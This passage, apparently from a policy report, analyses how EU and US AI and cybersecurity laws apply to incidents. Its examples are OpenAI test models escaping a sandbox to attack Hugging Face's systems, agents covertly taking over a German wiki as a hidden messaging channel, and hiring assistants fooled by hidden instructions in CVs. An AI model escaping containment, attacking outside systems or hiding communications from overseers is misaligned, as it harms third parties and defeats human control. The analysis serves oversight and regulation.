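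The incident also affected what the test could measure, because a model's score doesn't show how well it can solve the tasks if it copies the answers. But the escape was better evidence of cyber capability than most benchmark scores, because Hugging Face is a real company with its own security team. OpenAI concluded that the abilities its models had shown in tests carry over to real-world settings. One counterpoint is that Hugging Face's defenders caught the attack, though only after the models had reached its production systems.

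The cybersecurity duty in point (d) covers the developer's own model and infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, so this duty is clearly relevant. Point (d) doesn't protect other companies' servers, so the damage to Hugging Face falls under points (a) and (b), as a systemic risk that the developer has to find and reduce.

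A penetration test against outside thieves could easily have missed this danger, because it checks whether someone can break in, not whether a model already inside can get out. A test that tries to send data from the sandbox to the internet would provide evidence for two duties, since stolen weights could leave by the same route. OpenAI's technical report includes remedies such as tighter network protections, more confined execution and regular automated security testing, all of which could help prevent both theft and escape.

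The third duty is to report the incident. The same server logs are useful for all three duties, but OpenAI needs different information for each. For the evaluation, it needs to know what the models managed to do and how much help they had. For cybersecurity, it needs to know which defences failed. For the report, it also has to establish who suffered harm, how serious the harm was and when the company learned of it, all of which even an excellent technical analysis could leave out.

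### What a developer must report, and when

Under Article 55(1)(c), developers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and must include possible corrective measures. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said clearly that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

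It is harder to determine what counts as a serious incident. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the Act means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

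The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly fit any category on this list. Nobody died, and a website for sharing models is very unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. "Serious harm to property" is the most plausible category, but that depends on whether compromised servers and data count as property and how bad the damage was. The definition also refers to systems, while Article 55 is about models, but this is probably a smaller obstacle because the Commission treats AI agents as systems.

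The Code is clearer, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a category of their own. Its Safety and Security chapter gives signatories these deadlines for a first report:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights | 5 days |
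| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The time starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 16 July, for example, it had until 21 July. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

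OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). But the reporting deadline has a weakness, because it starts only when the developer becomes aware of an incident. A developer that overlooks warning signs for two months can still report on time, while one with better monitoring has to report sooner and probably more often. The number of reports a company files is therefore a poor measure of how safe its models are.

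A second OpenAI case shows the problem more clearly. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages on it in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Three days later, a Commission spokesman confirmed that an incident report had arrived and said there had been "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

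The spokesman would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so it isn't obvious that any of the Code's deadlines applied. One could call the takeover a cybersecurity breach, but whether it was serious is debatable. Yet a regulator would want to hear about agents that set up a hidden channel for themselves before they do any damage, so a definition based on harm is poorly suited to near misses.

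### Does the Act cover a model nobody has released?

Some critics doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 binds only companies that have placed a model on the market. Küsters concludes that the incident "likely falls outside" the Act's reporting rules because the test was internal and the model that escaped was unreleased. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

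That account leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, stresses that this model is a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider therefore has to secure it and report serious incidents. This seems right. A test of a model that is already on sale does not take place before that model reaches the market, even if the testers have reduced its refusals. (It also assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't count as a version of a model from before August 2025, whose duties would start only in August 2027.)

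It is unclear how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, but in August it wrote that the internal research model had "primarily" driven it. The reporting duty is easier to defend if GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, did a substantial part of the work. It probably didn't have to do most of it, since the Act's definition also covers a system that leads to harm indirectly. If GPT-5.6 Sol merely ran in the same test and the other model did everything that harmed Hugging Face, the argument for a reporting duty would be much weaker.

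Another reply to the critics is that the Code covers a model's whole life cycle, including before release. This shows what OpenAI promised to do but not what the Act requires, so a signatory could answer that a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the law.

Article 55(1)(b) of the Act offers better support. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. But the two provisions can be reconciled. A developer that sells a model may be responsible for how it developed that model, while a prototype that never reaches the market stays exempt. On this reading, a company could run its most dangerous experiments on models it doesn't intend to sell without having any duties under Article 55 for them.

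The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The models did attack a real company, but the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for tests that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside the laboratory, so it is hard to call the escape a real-world test.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the research model, which it describes as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the same pre-training run. The AI Office can ask, and the answer could matter more than any of the points above. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. If both came from the same run, the Commission could argue that the research model was a version of a model already on the market, and the exemption would not apply. If OpenAI trained it separately,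 the critics have a much stronger case.

Unlike Küsters, Bastians and Herbosch hold that the July incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is one of the 60 independent experts on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Küsters also worries mainly about future incidents. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, unrelated to any of its products, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. Under the critics' reading, Article 55 wouldn't require the developer to tell the AI Office, although the harm would be no smaller than if the model had been on sale. Other laws might still require the hospital to report the attack, but the hospital may not know that an AI model was behind it.

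Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release tests. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. New guidance would be the quickest fix, but it could not create a duty that the Act excludes. If Article 2(8) exempts such tests, the EU would have to change the law or rely on promises from the companies.

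### What the AI Office can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another and are backed by fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. In this case, it could ask for the test logs, the dates when staff raised concerns and the research model's training history.

Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from the Scientific Panel can be a reason for an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before these powers took effect, sets out how much access the Commission can request. It can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the same level of access as the provider's own employees. It can also make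 the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

That is far more than ENISA gets under its voluntary arrangements with developers. Access to the infrastructure could be especially useful after an escape, because the AI Office would need to examine the test environment as well as the model. It would be harder to arrange to evaluate the research model itself. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model, and the company could invoke the research exemption here too.

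Finding experts may also be difficult. The Commission has to consider experts' contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two of the better-known organisations in the field, to assess its models' behaviour in the incident. Such work could count against an evaluator that the Commission later wants to appoint. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

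Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The last three do little about a research model that was never on the market, so an order to improve the test environment would be more useful. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. OpenAI could, for example, offer some of the remedies in its technical report, which are currently only company plans. If the Commission made them binding, the AI Office could enforce them.

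Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies both to breaches of the main duties and to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for withholding. The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, so the missed warning signs could matter a great deal. An escape through an unknown flaw might not involve negligence, but negligence would be easier to argue if models had been breaking out for weeks.

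Before it can impose a fine, the Commission has to open formal proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Commission can use its other powers without opening proceedings. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures first, such as keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

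The timing could help OpenAI and Anthropic. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and the AI Office had promised signatories some leniency until 2 August. Either company could argue that the Commission may not punish it for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company hadn't corrected.

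### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests two days later in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and can fine the company if it ignores that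 one too.

The AI Office didn't ask every provider about safety. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients. On 9 October, she gave more detail to the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting that day on models escaping human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A developer could use much of the same material, such as a network plan and the results of attempts to get data out, to answer both that question and the one about theft. The question about outside evaluators needs different evidence, such as contracts and a record of which model versions they received.

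For some time it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent them formal requests after finding the documents insufficient. The Commission hadn't confirmed this at the time.

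The Commission has since sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". The date of the requests is uncertain, because Stanciuc puts them in October, while the first round went out in August. The October requests were most likely a separate, later round about the incidents, which would fit Virkkunen's remark that the AI Office had at first left out companies it was already talking to. The later requests asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

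Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only sent requests for information. According to the sources, it could deal with the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That would shift the dispute from point (c) of Article 55 to point (b), which explicitly refers to development. It would also suit the facts better, at least for OpenAI. Because OpenAI notified the AI Office, a case about reporting would have to show that the notification was late or incomplete, whereas a case about risk assessment could rely on the warning signs the company missed.

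Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covers either company's incidents, because they happened during testing. If the Commission goes ahead, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably raise the exemption as their first defence. The outcome may also depend on whether the AI Office has enough people. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. The Commission announced 38 more in July, but the office also has to supervise every other provider of general-purpose models.

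A quick fine is unlikely. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking effect for large platforms, but none of those early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

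## The Cyber Resilience Act and the technical standards

If a high-risk AI system meets the product-security rules in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), it can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. In other cases, a company that wants to use one test result for two legal duties usually has to show that the result fits both.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. It is not specific to AI. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name.

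### One declaration for two laws

Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act sets three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, such as secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. The manufacturer's processes must meet Part II, which covers finding and fixing flaws. The manufacturer must also use the EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the product's compliance, to demonstrate that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

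The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) leaves out the third condition when it summarises the rule, saying that a product which meets both parts of Annex I also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. If those two parts were enough, a hiring tool with up-to-date software and strong passwords could qualify even if any applicant could fool it with hidden text. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by stating that the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recital 77 of the AI Act describes the same rule and the same AI-specific risks.

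The condition is also slightly circular, because the company has to demonstrate Article 15's level of protection to be treated as meeting Article 15. A declaration of conformity is a short formal document, so the evidence has to be in the technical documentation that supports it. The company avoids a second set of paperwork but still has to run the test with doctored CVs.

The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the hiring company still needs to compare the system with recruiters and test it with reworded CVs. The rule works in only one direction, so a system that meets Article 15 still has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act separately.

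The July 2026 amendment copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to the amendment's recital 19, the aim was to make the link between the two laws more visible without changing it. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* says the new paragraph applies from 2 August 2026, but the paragraph will have no practical effect for over a year because neither set of requirements applies yet. Article 15 starts to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements start nine days later. A company that launches a hiring tool in those nine days may have to prove its cybersecurity under Article 15 directly.

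Under Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer follows the AI Act's conformity procedure for both laws, and the cybersecurity risk assessment can be part of the risk assessment the AI Act requires. For a hiring tool, the company normally assesses its own compliance, so the presumption usually depends on the company's own claims until an authority asks for the documents.

Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. If such a product would need a stricter security assessment under that Act, self-assessment under the AI Act doesn't replace it. The classification depends on the product's core function. A password manager sold by itself is an important product, but including one in a hiring assistant doesn't make the assistant an important product.

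The rule doesn't cover some high-risk systems, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices and certain vehicles and aircraft products, which have their own security requirements. The maker of an AI system for robot-assisted surgery therefore can't rely on the rule to meet Article 15. The developer of a general-purpose model can't rely on it for its duties under Article 55 either, because the rule only concerns high-risk systems.

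### The certification route

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is also presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a European cybersecurity scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, and the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. It again excludes accuracy and robustness.

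This limit matters for AI because the first European scheme, EUCC, is based on the Common Criteria, a long-standing method for evaluating products such as chips and smart cards. If the hiring company had its login component certified, the certificate could support its case on unauthorised access, but it would not show whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a CV. The company would need a scheme that tests for such attacks, or separate evidence for that part of Article 15.

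### A downloadable hiring assistant

Suppose the hiring company now sells its tool as a desktop assistant. Recruiters install it, and it reads applications from their mailboxes. It sends each one to the company's server, which adds instructions and passes the text to another developer's model.

The European Commission published guidance in July 2026 on what the Cyber Resilience Act covers. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that supervisory authorities are expected to look to it. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software is in scope if the user receives it and runs it on their own systems, while software that only runs remotely is generally out of scope. Remote processing is in scope as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and if the product can't perform one of its functions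 without it.

| Part | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The desktop app | Yes | Recruiters install it, and it connects to a network |
| The company's own server | Yes, as remote data processing | The company designed it, and the app can't score CVs without it |
| Another developer's model, reached online | Generally no | The model's developer designed the service independently |
| The same model, if its developer sells the assistant | Probably yes | The developer designed both the app and the service it depends on |
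| An open model included in the download | Yes, as part of the product | The company supplies it together with the app |
| Open model weights published alone, free of charge | Generally no | Publication without any monetisation doesn't count as commercial supply |

It is less clear whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers model weights sold by themselves. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and weights are mostly numbers. One could argue that they should be treated as software because they are useless without code, or that they are data. The question matters less once a company builds the weights into an app, because the app is a product either way.

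If the company offered the same assistant only as a website, the Cyber Resilience Act would generally not apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives a phone app as an example of a product, but excludes a web application used only in a browser unless it supports a product's functions. The website's maker couldn't use the presumption, even though it would face the same dishonest applicants and have the same duty under Article 15.

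If the company sold a general office assistant instead of a hiring tool, the Cyber Resilience Act would cover the downloadable software, but Article 15 of the AI Act wouldn't apply, so the company wouldn't need a presumption of compliance with it.

### Can a product with a fallible model be secure?

From 11 December 2027, the company must base the assistant's design on a cybersecurity risk assessment and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions fits this definition well. Since developers know that no current model resists every prompt injection, the rule, read strictly, would keep every assistant of this kind off the market.

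That reading is probably too strict, because Annex I applies its detailed requirements on the basis of the risk assessment, and the question is whether an attacker could exploit the product in practice. The company can limit what a fooled model can do. If the assistant can read applications but can't send emails or open other applicants' files, a hidden instruction can't make it leak applicants' files by those routes. The same instruction could still raise an applicant's score, so the company also needs a defence against that, such as comparing the visible text of a CV with the text the software extracts.

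Orrick reports that, under the guidance, the law's requirements, not the company's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs, determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. If no available measure reduces a risk enough, the company may have to change the assistant's design, functions or intended purpose.

The company must also check that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. This applies to an open model included in the download, even if it was free. The company must keep a software bill of materials, a formal list of the product's components, so that it can quickly tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the assistant. For an online model outside the product, it has to rely more on its contract with the developer.

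### Five years of support

The company has to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that. An assistant first sold in January 2028 would normally need support until January 2033. If the model's developer retired each version after 18 months, the company would have to replace the model at least three times in that period.

Throughout the support period, the company must test the product regularly and provide free security updates. According to Orrick, the company must also review whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same tests at fixed intervals isn't enough. A set of doctored CVs from 2028 would be a poor test in 2031 if it included none of the tricks applicants had learned since. How often the company should test depends on the product's risk.

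Some updates count as a substantial modification, which legally makes the assistant a new product and requires a new conformity assessment. Addleshaw Goddard explains that even a security update can count if it brings new or greater risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by changing data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach. Replacing one model with a similar one might not count, but letting the assistant send emails probably would.

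The AI Act uses the same term, but its test also covers accuracy and robustness. A new model could be just as secure as the old one but much worse at judging nurses' CVs. The company might then need a new assessment under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick notes that when the Cyber Resilience Act does require a new assessment, the company needn't repeat tests for aspects the change doesn't affect.

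### The duty that has already started

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to ENISA and to a national incident response team. This duty also covers products that go on sale before the rest of the law takes effect, so the company already has it if the hiring assistant is on the market.

Suppose a recruiter complains on Tuesday at 9 a.m. that an application containing hidden instructions made the assistant forward other people's CVs to a stranger. The company examines the logs and is reasonably certain by 3 p.m. that the attack was real. The time runs from that point, so an early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Friday. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. (For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month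 of the fuller notification.)

ENISA's reporting platform opened on the day the duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of a vulnerability, so manufacturers should record this themselves. TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* adds that the early-warning form requires little more than the manufacturer, the product and the type of notification. ENISA doesn't offer an automatic connection to the platform for now, so even companies with fully automated internal processes have to submit their reports there separately.

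A company doesn't have to report a vulnerability it finds through good-faith testing, because that isn't malicious exploitation. If its own testers get 40 of 100 doctored CVs past the assistant, it has to address the weakness but not file a report. If a real applicant gets even one white-text CV past the assistant, a literal reading of the law's definition could make that an actively exploited vulnerability, and an assistant used by thousands of employers might produce many such cases. The definition is unclear about how serious the exploitation must be, but the recital on this point uses the term "security breach", so authorities may expect something more serious than an undeserved interview.

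It can also be unclear whose vulnerability it is. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw from a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must generally tell the component's maintainer as well, unless the maintainer already knows. At least part of the assistant's weakness is probably in the company's product, because the company decided to mix untrusted CVs with its own instructions and to give the assistant access to a mailbox. If the model is online and outside the product, though, the company could say that the flaw belongs to someone else.

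The reporting duty continues after the support period ends. Authorities can't fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline.

More detailed advice on AI products has been slow to arrive. *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would prepare guidance on how the two laws fit together and had set up a group whose first meeting was due that November. The July 2026 guidance mentions the overlap but, according to Orrick, leaves the details to possible later guidance.

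### Which standards count

A harmonised standard could resolve many of these questions. It turns a general legal requirement into technical steps, and a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only when a reference to the standard appears in the Official Journal, though a finished standard may be useful before then.

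A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting the relevant standards for the AI Act. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers how to protect AI systems against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. This split follows the structure of Article 15, so a company has to use both to cover the whole article. The hiring company would test with doctored CVs under the first draft and with reworded CVs under the second.

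The Commission requested AI standards in 2023, originally due by April 2025. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and in October 2025 the two organisations agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

Even finished standards are unlikely to set an accuracy threshold for the hiring company. They are more likely to specify how to choose a measure, run the test and report the result, so the company would still have to justify its 90 per cent minimum.

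A different European standard is already complete. ETSI, a standards body that began in telecommunications, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets out baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 13 principles, which it groups into five phases of a system's life:

- Secure design has four principles: train staff to recognise AI threats, design for security as well as performance, assess and manage the risks, and enable people to take responsibility for the system.
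- Secure development has five: keep track of assets and protect them, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and carry out appropriate tests.
- Secure deployment has one, which concerns communication with users and other people the system affects.
- Secure maintenance has two: provide updates and monitor how the system behaves.
- Secure end of life has one: dispose of data and models properly.

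The standard is based on a British government code of practice, under which developers should also share their test findings with the organisations that run the system. This would help the hiring company, which has no right under the AI Act to the model developer's test results. The supply-chain principle is also useful, because a company following it has to consider where a model comes from before building on it.

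EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because it is not a harmonised standard cited under the Act. It is also a baseline, so following it wouldn't by itself show that a company has the state-of-the-art evaluations or the theft protection that the most advanced models need.

| Instrument | What it covers | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
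| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Delayed; not cited when the July 2026 amendment passed | Only once the Official Journal cites it |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems | Delayed; not cited when the July 2026 amendment passed | Only once the Official Journal cites it |
| Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act | Security of products with digital elements | None cited as of 27 July 2026 | For that Act once cited; Article 12 then links to Article 15 |
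| European cybersecurity certificate | Whatever the scheme tests | Depends on the scheme | For Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security of AI models and systems | Complete | No |
| Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models | In use | No |

Under the amended Article 40(2) of the AI Act, the Commission must also request standards that help companies comply jointly with the Act and the product laws listed in its Annex I. The Cyber Resilience Act isn't in that annex, so the request doesn't cover its overlap with the AI Act, which is the overlap that matters most for the hiring assistant.

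The AI Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and complying with one would give a presumption of conformity with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. No such standard exists yet. The current drafts address high-risk systems, and the ETSI standard covers models but does not give this presumption. A model developer can use the Code or the ETSI standard to support its case for compliance, but must itself be ready to defend the evidence.

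### Banks, essential services and several reports for one attack

Two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA, regulate the security of organisations rather than products. NIS2 requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and to check whether their measures work. DORA sets stricter rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms, some of which must undergo a penetration test modelled on real attackers at least once every three years.

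Some evidence can be used under more than one of these laws. A model developer that sells access over the internet probably provides a cloud service under NIS2, so a penetration test of its network could support both its NIS2 duties and its Article 55 duty to protect the model's infrastructure. If a bank buys the hiring assistant, the company can share the results of the doctored-CV tests for the bank's supplier checks. The bank's own penetration test is less useful to the company because it shows how secure the assistant is with that bank's network, permissions and staff. A bank that offers an AI assistant in its mobile app may have duties under both DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act. Noerr's *EU Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the July guidance has a section on when banking apps count as products.

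Incident reports are harder to share. Suppose an attacker uses the assistant to steal applicants' personal data from a bank:

- The company that makes the assistant sends its early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act within 24 hours.
- If the incident counts as major under DORA, the bank must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
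- The bank may also have to inform the data protection authority within 72 hours.
- If an attack on a hosting provider caused the theft and NIS2 covers that provider, it may have its own 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

If the attack also leads to a serious incident under the AI Act, that law requires another report. The same logs can support all these reports, but a financial supervisor wants to know about disruption to the bank, while ENISA needs to know whether other users of the assistant are in danger. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to coordinate their reports so that they don't contradict each other.

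In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports, run by ENISA, as part of a broader package on digital rules. A company could submit one report, and the relevant information would go to the authorities under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and two other laws. This would save time, especially for a bank that now uses several forms, but each law would keep its own test for what a company has to report. The proposal doesn't include the AI Act's serious-incident reports, and the AI amendment that became law in July 2026 doesn't create the portal.

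## Frontier AI laws in the United States

A developer that has tested a model for the EU can reuse most of the results in the United States, but must present them to different people and as evidence about a narrower kind of risk. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions and requirements. It reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism".

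None of the three laws covers the company with the hiring tool. They apply to developers that train very large models, and they don't require anyone's product to be accurate.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's database entry *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

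SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer would have duties under Article 55 of the AI Act but none under SB 53. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update these definitions.

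A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law doesn't specify any test or threshold, so compliance depends on what each company's framework promises. A company that runs two hacking tests a year is in breach if it promised four, even though a competitor that promised and ran only one complies.

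The assessments have to address "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
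- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item affects which EU tests can be reused. A test of whether a model can take over a network by itself fits the definition, but a test of how much the model helps a hacker who directs every step doesn't fit it well. The Code of Practice covers that danger too. The manipulation of large populations, one of the Code's four fixed risks, isn't on the list.

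The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against theft. This probably means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those of a model it sells online, because the law has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available. The phrase could also mean only the weights of models that aren't yet on sale.

When developers deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as its intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card.

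Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow enough that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas signatories of the EU Code must report such a theft within five days even if nobody is hurt.

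The attack on Hugging Face in July would probably not have counted as harm from a catastrophic risk, since nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Another category, which requires no injury, could still apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether breaking out of a test environment is deception is debatable. OpenAI could not claim an exemption on the grounds that the main model involved was an unreleased research model, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's research exemption. It covers any model above the compute threshold that the developer has trained.

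### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one close to California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state law to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

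| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
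| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

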